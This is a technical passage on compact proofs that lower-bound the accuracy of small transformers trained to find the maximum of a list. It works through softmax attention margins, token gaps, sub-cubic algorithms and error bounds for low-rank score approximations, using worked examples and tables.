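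ε / (1 − ε) < (D − s) / (B + s)

Here D − s is the smallest lead the right answer could have if all the weight were on the target. B + s is the largest lead a wrong answer could have if all the weight were on other tokens. Combining the two inequalities and solving for the margin gives

γ > ln[ c(B + s) / ((K − c)(D − s)) ]

This formula requires B + s to be positive and D to exceed s. If D does not exceed s, no margin is enough, because the bound on the wrong answer's lead is s − D even when nothing leaks. This can happen because the direct path outweighs copying, or because copying itself fails. Copying fails for the smallest few tokens in the trained models, whose D is negative, which means that attending to one of them favours some other answer.

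At the other extreme, the logarithm is negative when c(B + s) is smaller than (K − c)(D − s). The guarantee then holds even if another token scores slightly higher than the target. If every position holds the largest number, c is 0 and there is no leak, so D > s is enough.

### An illustrative example

Suppose D = 20, B = 30 and s = 5 for a list of four numbers in which the largest occurs once, so K = 4 and c = 3. These figures are illustrative, not measurements, though they are in keeping with the averages that Gross and colleagues report for copying and the direct path. The leak must stay below

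(20 − 5) / (20 + 30) = 0.30

and the score margin must exceed

ln[ (3 × 35) / (1 × 15) ] = ln 7 ≈ 1.95

At 1.236 per token, a distance of 1 gives a margin of 1.24, which is too small, and a distance of 2 gives 2.47, which is enough. So the other numbers must be at least 2 below the largest.

| Distance | Score margin | Leak at most | Wrong answer's lead at most | Correct answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
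| 1 | 1.24 | 46.6% | +8.3 | No |
| 2 | 2.47 | 20.2% | −4.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.71 | 6.9% | −11.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.94 | 2.1% | −14.0 | Yes |

As the distance grows, the last bound approaches s − D = −15, the value for perfect attention.

The required margin is smaller for lists that repeat the largest number. The margin must exceed 0.85 with two copies and −0.25 with three, so a distance of 1 is enough in both cases. If D, B and s were the same for every largest number, the condition would fail only for lists where the largest number occurs once and some other number is exactly one below it. There are 1,000,188 such lists, so the proof would guarantee an accuracy of about 94%.

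The model may still be right on many of the lists that the proof leaves out. For the list 17, 30, 41, 42, the leak is 22.5%, which is below the limit of 30%, so with these figures the model must answer 42. The margin alone can't prove this, because it only guarantees a leak of at most 46.6%. The leak does reach 46.6% for the list 41, 41, 41, 42. The model will answer 41 there if attending to a 41 favours that answer by the full 30 and the side terms are also at their worst.

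Changing the figures shows which of them matter most (again with K = 4 and c = 3):

| D | B | s | Leak must be below | Margin must exceed | Smallest sufficient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 5 | 30% | 1.95 | 2 |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 18.8% | 2.56 | 3 |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 10% | 3.30 | 3 |
| 20 | 30 | 19 | 2% | 4.99 | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 2.8% | 4.65 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | None | None | None |

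Doubling the value spread adds only 0.62 to the required margin, about half a token, because B appears inside a logarithm. The difference between D and s matters more. Each time it shrinks tenfold, with B + s unchanged, the required margin rises by 2.3, and when it reaches zero there is no guarantee. Longer lists need a slightly larger margin. With the first row's figures and a list of 20 numbers whose largest occurs once, the margin must exceed 3.79, which corresponds to a distance of 4.

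### How discrete outputs absorb error

Leaked attention weight almost always changes the logits, but the condition only requires the correct answer to have the highest logit. A lead of 0.1 produces the same answer as a lead of 15, so the error doesn't affect the model's answer as long as some lead remains.

This argument depends on measuring accuracy. Log-loss, the usual training objective, depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer, so a smaller lead means a higher loss even if the answer is the same. Gross and colleagues explain that their brute-force and cubic proofs would extend to log-loss by using the logit differences themselves instead of checking only whether they are negative. The sub-cubic proofs would need an extra bound for lists in which another number is too close to the largest. An accuracy proof can count each of these lists as wrong, which lowers the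 guaranteed number of correct answers by at most one per list, but the log-loss on a single list has no fixed maximum.

In a network with several layers, a later layer can remove the error before it reaches the output. Yang and colleagues do this for attention that reads a 0 or a 1. Leaking a share ε of the weight moves the result by at most ε, so a leak of up to 25% leaves a true 0 at or below 1/4 and a true 1 at or above 3/4. The next part of the network then computes

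f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3/4)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is exactly 0 up to 1/4 and exactly 1 from 3/4 onwards. It therefore restores the value that hard attention would have read, and later layers start from an exact input. The range between 1/4 and 3/4 is necessary because a layer of this kind computes a continuous function, which can rise steeply but can't jump.

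Rounding works only if the possible values stay a fixed distance apart. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier transformer that decides whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Its outputs for yes and no get closer together as the string gets longer, so a later component that requires a fixed separation can't use them.

The leak must be smaller when a value has more than two possibilities. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, construct transformers for strings of nested brackets, where ([]) is valid and ([)] is not. To determine which closing bracket may come next, one layer fetches the type of bracket that is still open, or a vector of zeros if none is open. They encode each bracket type as a list of entries, each 1 or −1, so every entry of the fetched vector should be −1, 0 or 1.

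For values like these, a weight above 2/3 on the right position is enough to recover each entry exactly. Because the leaked weight ε falls on values between −1 and 1, a true 1 comes out as at least 1 − 2ε, a true −1 as at most −(1 − 2ε), and a true 0 as something between −ε and ε. These ranges don't overlap if 1 − 2ε is greater than ε, that is, if ε is below 1/3. Results above 1/3 then stand for 1, results below −1/3 for −1, and anything between for 0. At a weight of exactly 2/3 the method fails, because a 1 and a 0 can both come out as 1/3. A continuous layer also needs a gap between the ranges. A weight of at least 3/4 provides one, since a true 0 then gives at most 1/4 and a true 1 gives at least 1/2.

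Hayakawa and Sato treat recognising valid strings and generating them as separate tasks, and only recognition has a discrete final output. Their network accepts or rejects a string based on the sign of a number, so an error too small to change the sign doesn't affect the answer. When generating strings, the network outputs probabilities for the next symbol. Softmax can't give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so they require only that the network can approximate the correct probabilities to any chosen precision.

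The same argument works for any finite set of numbers. If neighbouring values are at least δ apart and the whole set spans a width W, hard attention's output is recoverable when

ε < δ / (δ + W)

For −1, 0 and 1, δ is 1 and W is 2, which gives 1/3 again. If a model stored the numbers 0 to 63 as points on a single scale, W would be 63 and the leak would have to be below 1/64. With four positions and one copy of the target, that requires a margin of 5.24, or a distance of 5 at the average slope. The Max-of-4 models can tolerate a larger leak because each possible answer has its own logit, so mixing a 12 and a 50 raises the logits for 12 and 50 instead of producing a number in between.

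## How the Max-of-K proof uses the margin

A proof that checked the condition for a correct answer separately on each of the 16,777,216 lists would take about as much work as running the model on them. The sub-cubic proofs by Gross and colleagues check it once for each large group of lists, using the smallest score margin and the most harmful values possible in the group. "Sub-cubic" means that the amount of computation grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. The computation C can go through all pairs of tokens, such as every largest token with every query token, but it can't also go through every possible third token for each pair, as the cubic proof does.

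### Grouping the lists

All lists in a group have the same largest token m, the same query token q in the last position, and the same number c of positions that hold tokens other than m. The proof also sets a token gap g for the group, a whole number that is normally at least 1. It covers only the lists in which every token other than m, including q if q is not m, is at least g below m.

When m = 50, q = 20, c = 3 and g = 2, the list contains a single 50, which can be in any of the first three positions. The last position holds the 20, and each of the two remaining positions can hold anything from 0 to 48. There are 3 × 49² = 7,203 such lists, and C certifies either all of them or none.

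There are 6,301 groups for lists of four numbers with a vocabulary of 64. The number of groups grows with the square of the vocabulary size and linearly with the list length K, while the number of lists grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power K.

### The calculation for one group

Write a(t) = EQKE[q, t]/√32 for the token part of a score and b(i) = EQKP[q, i]/√32 for the positional part. The calculation uses these together with the value lead D, the value spread B and the side terms s:

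1. Find the highest a(t) among all tokens from 0 to m − g. Subtracting it from a(m) gives the smallest margin that the tokens in this group allow, leaving positions aside.
2. Arrange the positions in the worst order, with the copies of m where b(i) is lowest and the other tokens where it is highest. The last position stays as it is, because the group fixes whether it holds m.
3. Run softmax with a(m) for each copy of m and the highest score from step 1 for every other token. Add up the weights on the copies of m and call the total W.
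4. Compute s − W·D + (1 − W)·B.
5. If the result is negative, add the number of lists in the group to the count of correct answers. Otherwise, add nothing.

After going through all the groups, C divides the count by 64⁴ and returns the result as the bound. Algorithms 5 and 6 in the paper's appendix give pseudocode for the procedure.

In the example group, the highest-scoring token that the gap allows is 48, if scores rise by 1.236 per token. Its score is 2.47 below that of the 50. Suppose the positional parts are −0.3, 0 and 0.3 at the first three positions and 0 at the last. The worst order puts the 50 in the first position. Its exponential, measured against a 48 with no positional part, is e^(2.47 − 0.3) ≈ 8.78, and those of the other positions are 1, 1.35 and 1. W is therefore 8.78/12.13, or 72.4%. With the illustrative figures from before, D = 20, B = 30 and s = 5, step 4 gives

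5 − 0.724 × 20 + 0.276 × 30 ≈ −1.2

so C counts all 7,203 lists as correct.

The general formula for the leak would have failed here. It uses only the margin, which could be as low as 2.47 − 0.6 = 1.87 once positions are included, and it treats all three other tokens as if they had the highest positional part. Its bound on the leak is therefore 31.6%, compared with 27.6% from softmax, and step 4 would come to +0.8. Softmax takes only four exponentials to compute, so there is little reason to use the looser formula in a proof.

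The calculation evaluates softmax at the smallest margin and assumes that all the leaked weight goes to the most harmful token. It never replaces softmax with hard argmax, which would set W to 1. It resembles picking one token in that C tracks what attending to m contributes and treats all the other tokens as a single worst case.

### Why the certificate is valid

Take any list in the group. Raising the scores of its other tokens to the highest score from step 1 can only reduce the weight on m, and so can moving the copies of m to positions with lower positional parts. The real weight on m is therefore at least W. If D + B is positive, as it is for a model that copies, losing weight on m can only help the wrong answers. The result of step 4 is then an upper limit on how far any wrong answer leads the right one in the real model. (If D + B is negative, more attention to m is worse, so the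 algorithm uses the largest possible weight on m. It runs softmax a second time, with the margin at its largest and the positions in the opposite order.)

When every position holds m, c is 0, so no attention can go to any other token. C then skips softmax and compares the right answer with each wrong answer directly.

The argument doesn't assume that larger tokens get higher scores. Suppose a badly trained model gave token 20 a higher score than any other token up to 45. Step 1 would then use token 20's score for every m between 20 + g and 45. The margins would be negative, so C would probably certify few of those groups.

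Finding the highest score this way takes little computation. C goes through the key tokens in order and keeps the highest score so far, which takes one comparison per token. It does this separately for each query token because the margins differ slightly between query tokens. Gross and colleagues see in their heatmaps of EQKE that some query tokens focus attention on large numbers better than others.

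The worst order is also easy to find because step 3 uses only two different token scores, so giving a better-attended position to one of the other tokens always takes weight away from m. With three different tokens, swapping two of them also changes the third one's weight, and the swap can help or hurt depending on the rest of the list. The cubic proof therefore needs a longer argument.

Gross and colleagues prove the result about the worst order, but only sketch the proofs that the three worst cases can be taken separately and that the whole algorithm returns a valid bound. The argument above suggests that the missing steps are short, but the sub-cubic version of Q is still less fully written out than the cubic one.

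### What the token gap buys and costs

With a gap of 1, the group would include lists such as 48, 49, 50, 20, and step 1 would have to use the score of the 49. The weight on the 50 would fall to 43%, and step 4 would give about +13. Widening the gap to 2 excludes those lists and lets C certify the rest. The excluded lists count as wrong, even though the model gets nearly all of them right.

To see what a fixed gap costs, consider a largest token m that is at least g. A list that meets the gap uses only m and the m − g + 1 tokens from 0 to m − g. There are (m − g + 2)⁴ lists made of these tokens, and (m − g + 1)⁴ of them don't contain m, so the number that count towards m is

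(m − g + 2)⁴ − (m − g + 1)⁴

When we add this up for every m from g to 63, neighbouring terms cancel and leave (65 − g)⁴ − 1. (A handful of lists whose largest number is below g also qualify.) The share of lists that C can certify is therefore at most about

((65 − g)/64)⁴

| Gap g | Score margin at 1.236 per token | Leak at most (largest number occurs once) | Share of lists that meet the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
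| 1 | 1.24 | 46.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 20.2% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 3.71 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4.94 | 2.1% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 6.18 | 0.6% | 77.2% |
| 6 | 7.42 | 0.2% | 72.2% |

Each additional unit of gap loses five or six percentage points. The leak falls much faster, but reducing it further has no benefit once a group passes, so the best gap for a group is usually the smallest one at which it passes.

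For this reason, the algorithm accepts a different gap for each combination of m, q and c, so lists that repeat the largest number can use a smaller gap. The theorem holds for any choice of gaps, so one can search for good gaps by any method and include only the final run in the proof.

The same gap excludes a larger share of longer lists, since every number has to respect it. The share of lists that satisfy a gap of g is ((65 − g)/64)^K, where K is the list length. At a gap of 2, this share falls from 94% for lists of four to 73% for lists of twenty. With a larger vocabulary, the same gap excludes fewer lists, because near-ties are rarer among random numbers from a wider range.

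The printed pseudocode appears to contain a small counting error. It requires the other tokens to be at most m − g, which allows m − g + 1 values including 0, but it counts only m − g values for each position other than the last. In the example group, it would count 3 × 48² = 6,912 lists instead of 7,203. C could then return at most 89.5% instead of 93.9% at a fixed gap of 2, and at most 78.5% instead of 82.5% at a gap of 4. Undercounting correct lists can't make the theorem false. The published bounds come from the team's code, which may not have the same error.

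### Where the proof gives accuracy away

Step 4 combines worst cases that need not occur together, which makes the bound lower than it needs to be. The most basic example combines the worst case for attention with the worst case for value. Step 1 uses the small token with the highest score, while B comes from the small token that does the most harm per unit of weight, and these are usually different tokens. In the earlier example of candidates A and B, the right answer led by 19.9 or 14.1, depending on which candidate was in the list. A calculation like step 4 would combine candidate A's harm with candidate B's score and give a lead of only 11.9. Matching each token's harm with its own score would require checking every small token for every pair of m and q, which is the cubic work the proof has to avoid.

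Step 3 also discards information about the token in the last position. That token's identity is known, but the step gives it the highest score of any token the gap allows. In the example group, the 20 draws practically no attention because its score is about 37 below the 50's, but the calculation treats it as another 48. Using its real score would raise W from 72% to 79% with no extra softmax evaluations.

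The way the proof handles wrong answers also adds slack. As in the condition for a single list, D, B and s can come from different wrong answers. The printed algorithm adds further slack because, for the spread and the direct path, it uses the highest entry in a row of the table minus the lowest, rather than how far a wrong answer is above the right one. This covers every possible right answer at once.

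This matters for the direct path, which favours larger answers. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the logit for each step in answer size. Its contributions to the answers 0 and 63 then differ by 6.3, and the printed algorithm includes that whole amount in s. But if the largest number in the list is 50, the direct path can favour a wrong answer by at most 1.3, the difference between 50 and 63. Measuring from the right answer's entry would avoid this loss and stay within the compute budget, since it takes only one subtraction for each pair of query token and largest token.

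C also keeps or discards each group as a whole. If step 4 gives a positive number, C discards all 7,203 lists, even though the hypothetical list it used may not be one of them.

### The mean+diff trick

What Gross and colleagues call the mean+diff trick can recover some of the lost accuracy. It applies when the proof needs the largest possible sum of two terms that share a variable. Let f(x, y) be the direct path's contribution to answer y when the query token is x, and let h(y, z) be the contribution to answer y from attending to the largest token z. Finding the exact maximum of f(x, y) + h(y, z) requires checking all 64³ combinations of x, y and z. Maximizing f and h separately takes less compute, but it lets y be one answer in f and another in h.

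The trick is to split f into its average over x, written f̄(y), and what remains. The average no longer depends on x, so the proof can add it to h for the same answer y before taking the maximum:

max [f(x, y) + h(y, z)] ≤ max [f̄(y) + h(y, z)] + max [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

Each maximum on the right involves only two variables. The inequality holds for any f and h, but it is useful only when f changes little with x.

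This small example has one largest token, two query tokens and two wrong answers. Each number is how much higher one part of the model scores a wrong answer than the right one.

| | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, query token 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Direct path, query token 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Average over the query tokens | 4.5 | −4 |
| Attending to the largest token | −12 | −4 |

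Adding the entries exactly gives 5 − 12 = −7 for the first wrong answer and −3 − 4 = −7 for the second, so both score at least 7 below the right answer. The separate maxima, 5 and −4, sum to +1, so a proof based on them would fail. The mean+diff trick takes the larger of 4.5 − 12 and −4 − 4, which is −7.5, and adds the largest deviation from an average, which is 1. The result is −6.5, close to the exact value of −7.

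The trick's result differs from the exact maximum by at most twice the largest deviation, whereas the error from taking separate maxima has no limit. If the deviations are large, however, the trick can give a looser bound than the separate maxima. Suppose the direct path contributes −10 or 0 to one answer, depending on the query token, and everything else is 0. The separate maxima then give the exact worst case of 0, but the trick gives 5.

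The trick works well on the trained models because their direct path's bias towards larger answers is nearly the same for every query token, so most of it survives in the average. The proof can then add the average to the value lead separately for each answer, and has to use the worst-case value only for the small remainder. Gross and colleagues also find that replacing each row of EU with the average row hardly changes the bound, and conclude from this that the direct path depends little on the query token.

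The inequality holds for any function f̄ of y, not just the average, and a well-chosen one can leave smaller deviations. Splitting the position vectors into their average P̄ and the deviations from it uses the same idea. Gross and colleagues use the trick at several points in the calculation and combine it with other ways of reducing computation, which gives them 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof.

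### Results for lists of different lengths

For the Max-of-4 models, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.702 ± 0.033 on average, using about 2²¹ operations. Brute force takes roughly 67 million times as many. Without the mean+diff trick, the bound is 0.349 ± 0.080 with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues applied the same proofs to 604 more models, trained on longer lists or with a vocabulary of 128. They estimated these models' true accuracy by sampling because running them on every input wasn't feasible.

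| List length K | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Sub-cubic bound | Without mean+diff | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.705 ± 0.031 | 0.405 ± 0.073 | 2²² |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.674 ± 0.028 | 0.539 ± 0.061 | 2²³ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.561 ± 0.043 | 0.486 ± 0.060 | 2²⁴ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.622 ± 0.031 | 0.390 ± 0.070 | 2²⁴ |

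Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the sub-cubic proof's computation by about eight, compared with 2¹⁰¹ for brute force. Two steps determine how the sub-cubic proof's computation grows. Multiplying out the 64 × 64 tables takes time proportional to the vocabulary size squared times the length of the model's vectors, regardless of K. Running softmax on every group takes time proportional to the vocabulary size squared times K², because both the number of groups and the number of positions in each group grow with K.

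A bound of 70% is far below the models' true accuracy, but well above the 6% that a program would get by always answering 63. The gap narrows as the lists get longer. With twenty numbers, the bound falls to 56%, while always answering 63 is right 27% of the time because a longer list is more likely to contain a 63.

The lists excluded by the token gap could account for most of this decline. For K = 4, 5, 10 and 20, the shares of lists that meet a gap of 2 are 94%, 92%, 85% and 73%. Dividing the average bounds by these shares gives 0.75, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.77, which are nearly constant. We would see this pattern if a gap of 2 were enough for about three quarters of the lists and no gap of any size were enough for the others. This is only a rough fit to averages, and other mixtures of gaps could produce the same numbers. The gap also can't be the whole explanation, because with a vocabulary of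 128 tokens and lists of ten, a gap of 2 excludes less than 8% of lists, but the bound is lower than with 64 tokens.

The mean+diff trick adds 35 percentage points to the bound for lists of four but only 7.5 for lists of twenty. Results for individual models and variants can lie anywhere between the two columns. The slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, from a 2024 talk on the same work, show a sub-cubic bound of about 55% for a model whose true accuracy is 99.73%.

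### Margin arguments in other recent work

The field of compact proofs is still small. *Evaluating Explanations* cites three papers on the method up to 2025, including the Max-of-K paper. Work with different aims has used similar margin arguments.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) proves that a network with explicitly specified weights gives correct answers with ordinary softmax. The proof starts from an ideal version of the network in which attention doesn't leak and the right answer leads by at least 1. It then tracks the error from leaked weight through the first attention layer and into the second. Some of that weight may fall on early positions whose contents are meaningless, but the error this adds is limited because their values stay within a known range. The Max-of-K proof makes the same comparison of leaked weight, value range and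 lead. In the 2026 paper, however, the weights are designed, so the proof can scale up the attention scores until the total error is smaller than the lead, whereas a proof about a trained model has to use the margins that training produced.

Verification tools for transformers use calculations closer to the one in step 3. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives a margin bound from the same inequality, R ≤ (n − 1)e^(−γ). It also bounds each attention weight when each score is known only to within an interval. A position's weight is smallest when its own score is at the bottom of its interval and all the other scores are at the top of theirs. Steps 1 to 3 use the same worst case for the copies of m.

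*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) adds the values to this calculation. Given an interval for each score and a lower bound on each position's value, it finds the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted sum. It then combines these minima into a guarantee for every input in a chosen set. Because each position keeps its own value, a harmful token with a low score no longer has to be treated as if it received a lot of attention.

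For the groups in the sub-cubic proof, an exact minimum of this kind would help mainly in the last position. When q isn't m, the score and value of that position are known, and using them would avoid treating the 20 in the example group as another 48. The exact minimum wouldn't help in the other positions that don't hold m, because any token from 0 to m − g can appear in them. These positions would all have the same range of token scores and the same worst value, so the minimum would again combine the highest score with the most harmful value, as steps 3 and 4 already do. To gain more from the exact calculation, a proof would have to divide the lists into smaller groups, for example by their second-largest number, and run softmax on more of them.

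## When the scores are known only approximately

The sub-cubic calculation uses score margins from EQKE, the 64 × 64 table of token scores. Computing that table means multiplying four matrices, of sizes 64 × 32, 32 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 64. The final multiplication takes 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 steps, or v²d in general, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the model's vectors. For one attention head in a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 1,000, that would be 2.5 trillion steps.

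A proof can skip this multiplication by using a simpler table that is nearly the same. The margins will be slightly wrong, so the proof also needs an upper bound on the error. For the Max-of-K models, a good simpler table is easy to find, but showing that the error is small without doing the multiplication is much harder.

### A rank-one approximation of the scores

A matrix has rank one if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. A 64 × 64 rank-one matrix can be described with 128 numbers instead of 4,096. If the scores depended only on the key token, EQKE would be exactly rank one, and the number for the row would be the same for every query token.

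Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, with a singular value measuring the size of each. Gross and colleagues find that the first singular value of EQKE is 7,800 ± 380 and the second is 13.1 ± 2.8. For a 64 × 64 table, dividing by 64 gives the root-mean-square entry of each component, about 122 and 0.2. The first component's row factors are nearly constant, at 0.1243 ± 0.0003, and its column factors rise with the size of the key token, so it represents the rule "attend more to bigger tokens".

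Because EQKE is a product of narrow matrices, one can find its first component in about vd² steps, without filling in the table, which would take about v²d steps. This reduces the work by a factor of v/d, which is only 2 for the Max-of-4 models but would be 50 for the language model above.

The exact sub-cubic proof didn't need to assume that scores grow with token size. Gross and colleagues remark that the approximate case is the first where the limit on proof length is tight enough that the proof must include a statement about how the model attends to the largest token.

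### How score error reduces the margin

For a fixed query token, write the true score of token t as â(t) + e(t), where â(t) is the approximate score and e(t) is the error. The largest token m then beats t by

[â(m) − â(t)] + [e(m) − e(t)]

Suppose no two score errors in the row differ by more than δ. The true margin is then at least the approximate margin minus δ. Using this lower value multiplies the simple bound on the leaked weight by e^δ, which is about 2.7 for δ = 1 and about 20 for δ = 3.

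A limit r on the size of each error is less useful, because one score could be too high by r and the other too low by r, which lowers the margin by up to 2r. If all the errors in a row are equal, they cancel in every difference between scores, and softmax gives exactly the same weights however large r is.

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*, prove the softmax bound for errors of size r. Their subject is statistics. They use a form of attention to pick out the informative part of each observation, such as the word that shows whether an online comment is positive, and the scores vary randomly around their expected values. Suppose the right item's expected score is γ above all the others, and every actual score is within r of its expected value. As long as γ is greater than 2r, each softmax weight is then within

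(n − 1)e^(−(γ − 2r))

of the weight that hard attention would give. This is the simple bound with 2r taken off the margin. The argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it applies just as well to a table that someone has deliberately simplified.

Peng and colleagues then use a more convenient condition, which limits the leak to ε if γ is at least 4r and at least 2·ln((n − 1)/ε). With four positions, a leak of 1% and r = 0.2, this condition requires a margin of 11.4, while subtracting the error directly requires only 5.7 + 0.4 = 6.1. They also note that rescaling the scores doesn't improve the ratio of margin to error, since both grow by the same factor. Making the attention sharper therefore won't help if the error is larger than the margin.

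In the sub-cubic algorithm, an approximate score table changes only how C calculates the margin. C computes the margin from the approximate scores, then subtracts a bound on how much the score errors can differ for that query token. This again substitutes the worst case, in which the error always favors the wrong tokens.

### Four bounds on the same error

With the plain rank-one approximation, the largest singular value of the error is the second singular value of EQKE, which is just under 15 for the model that Gross and colleagues examine most closely. They reduce this value by removing more structure before bounding what remains. They split each of the two outer matrices into two rank-one parts and a remainder, and each of the two inner matrices into one rank-one part and a remainder. Multiplying these out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one,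 so the product also has rank one and is quick to compute exactly. The last product, of the four remainders, is the error matrix.

For that model, the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the error matrix is just under 1.85. Computing this difference requires multiplying out the four remainders. Gross and colleagues compare it with three bounds that avoid the full multiplication.

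All of these figures are on the scale of EQKE, before division by √32 ≈ 5.66. The full algorithm in the paper's appendix subtracts the error before dividing, so dividing the error bounds by 5.66 gives the loss of score margin. The last three columns of the table are arithmetic, not results from the paper. They use the illustrative example with D = 20, B = 30 and s = 5, which needed a margin of 1.95, with the average slope of 1.236 and no positional terms.

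| How one bounds the error | Bound before division | Score margin lost | Token gap needed | Share of lists that meet the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True largest row difference | 1.85 | 0.33 | 2 | 93.9% |
| Largest singular value of the error matrix | 10.7 | 1.9 | 4 | 82.5% |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 43 | 7.6 | 8 | 62.9% |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,732 | 483 | None | Almost none |

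With exact scores the example also needed a gap of 2, so the true error does not raise the required gap here. It can raise it when a group passes by a smaller amount. The group with m = 50, q = 20, c = 3 and g = 2 passed by 1.2 with exact scores and small positional terms. Taking another 0.33 off its margin makes it fail by 2.3, and it then needs a gap of 3.

The bound of 10.7 comes from the error matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Here it is just under 7.6. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere gives column i minus column j. That vector has length √2, so the result has length at most √2 times the largest singular value, or 10.7, and no single entry can be bigger than the length. The bound is loose because the length combines the differences for all 64 query tokens, while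 only the largest difference matters for the proof.

The bound of 43 comes from treating the four factors separately. Their largest singular values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. A product of matrices can't lengthen a vector by more than the product of these values, about 30, and multiplying by √2 gives 43. The product reaches that limit only if the direction each matrix stretches most comes out exactly along the direction the next one stretches most. In the real model these directions don't line up, so the product stretches vectors by at most 7.6. Gross and colleagues point out that one can find the 7.6 without first multiplying out the error matrix, so the looser bound of 43 is unnecessary.

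A proof that uses even less computation has to avoid computing singular values. It could instead use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the largest singular value. The norms of the four factors are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and their product is 1,932. The resulting loss is 483. The model's scores span only around 78 from the smallest token to the largest, about a sixth of that loss, so no gap between tokens is large enough to offset it. The only lists that need no margin are the 64 that repeat a single number.

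The huge number comes mainly from calculating a norm for each factor and then multiplying the norms, not from using the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm of the whole error matrix is only about 12, which would give a usable bound of 17.

### Why the errors compound on paper

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. The entries of the four remainders look like random noise and are roughly normally distributed. When noise passes through several matrices, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, but a proof that uses only the size of each matrix has to allow for the case where none of them do.

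To test how much error real noise would produce, they filled the four remainders with random numbers of the same typical size. The largest row difference averaged 1.31 ± 0.13, compared with 1.85 in the actual model. The model's error is therefore somewhat larger than noise would produce, but far closer to that level than to any of the bounds. The excess is concentrated at large query and key tokens. They guess that training tolerates more error there because a large maximum is more likely to be well above the runner-up.

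The experiment makes it plausible that the errors cancel, but doesn't prove it. The theorem is about one particular set of matrices, and their errors can still add up even if the matrices look random. Multiplying the matrices out would settle the question, but the approximation was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

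The same multiplication happens between the layers of a larger network. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the error bound for each layer is the previous layer's bound times the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, plus the new error from the layer itself. If each of ten layers could double a difference, the final bound would multiply an error at the start by about a thousand, even if no real input causes such growth.

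### The max row-diff trick

One way to avoid some of this loss is to bound row differences directly, since they are what the margin depends on. Let A and B be two matrices. An entry in row r of the product AB is a sum of terms A[r, k]·B[k, i], so the difference between columns i and j is the sum of A[r, k]·(B[k, i] − B[k, j]). Replacing each difference by the largest one in row k of B gives

largest difference in row r of AB ≤ Σ_k |A[r, k]| · (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B)

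The largest value of the right-hand side over all rows r then bounds every row of the product. Gross and colleagues call this the max row-diff trick.

For example, let a row of A be (1, −0.5) and let B have two rows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second row of B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Row of AB (first row minus half the second) | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 |

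The trick gives 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, but the true largest difference is 3. It overshoots because it maximizes over pairs of columns separately for each row of B. The first row contributes most for column 1 minus column 3, and the second for column 3 minus column 2, so no single pair gives both maxima.

Multiplying the singular values of the two factors would give 8.2 in this example. The trick is also unaffected by anything the columns have in common. If we add 100 to every entry in the first row of B, the differences stay the same, so the trick still gives 4.5, but the singular-value bound rises above 270.

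The trick takes fewer steps because it computes the spread of each row of B only once. For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, it takes about 4,096 steps instead of 131,072.

Gross and colleagues can apply it to the scores by multiplying the first three remainders together to get A and using the last one as B. Each row of B then holds one coordinate of all 64 token vectors. Its spread is small because the tokens differ little in any one coordinate once the main components are removed. For the same model as before, this bounds the error at 7.94, better than the 10.7 from the singular value of the finished product. Removing two components from each of the four matrices lowers the bound to 5.67. Adding the mean+diff trick barely lowers it further, to 5.66, because the components already removed contain most of what the rows share.

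In score units, 7.94 and 5.67 are 1.40 and 1.00. The illustrative example would require a gap of 3 with either error, and 88.1% of lists meet that requirement. But when its positional terms are included, the example group with m = 50 passes at a gap of 3 if the error is 1.00 and needs a gap of 4 if it is 1.40.

Multiplying three of the matrices together still takes vd² steps. A recursive version of the trick takes a number of steps proportional to the number of entries in the matrices. It works backwards through the four matrices, using the absolute value of every entry in the first three. But absolute values can't cancel, so while a sum of 32 terms with random signs is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times the size of one term, the sum of their absolute values is closer to 32 times. The recursive bound on the error is 97.06, or 17.2 in score units. With this bound, the illustrative example would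 need a gap of at least 16, which only 34.4% of lists have.

### The accuracy that remains

Gross and colleagues ran proofs with these error bounds on all 151 Max-of-4 models:

| Treatment of the scores | Accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank approximation, with the max row-diff trick | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² |
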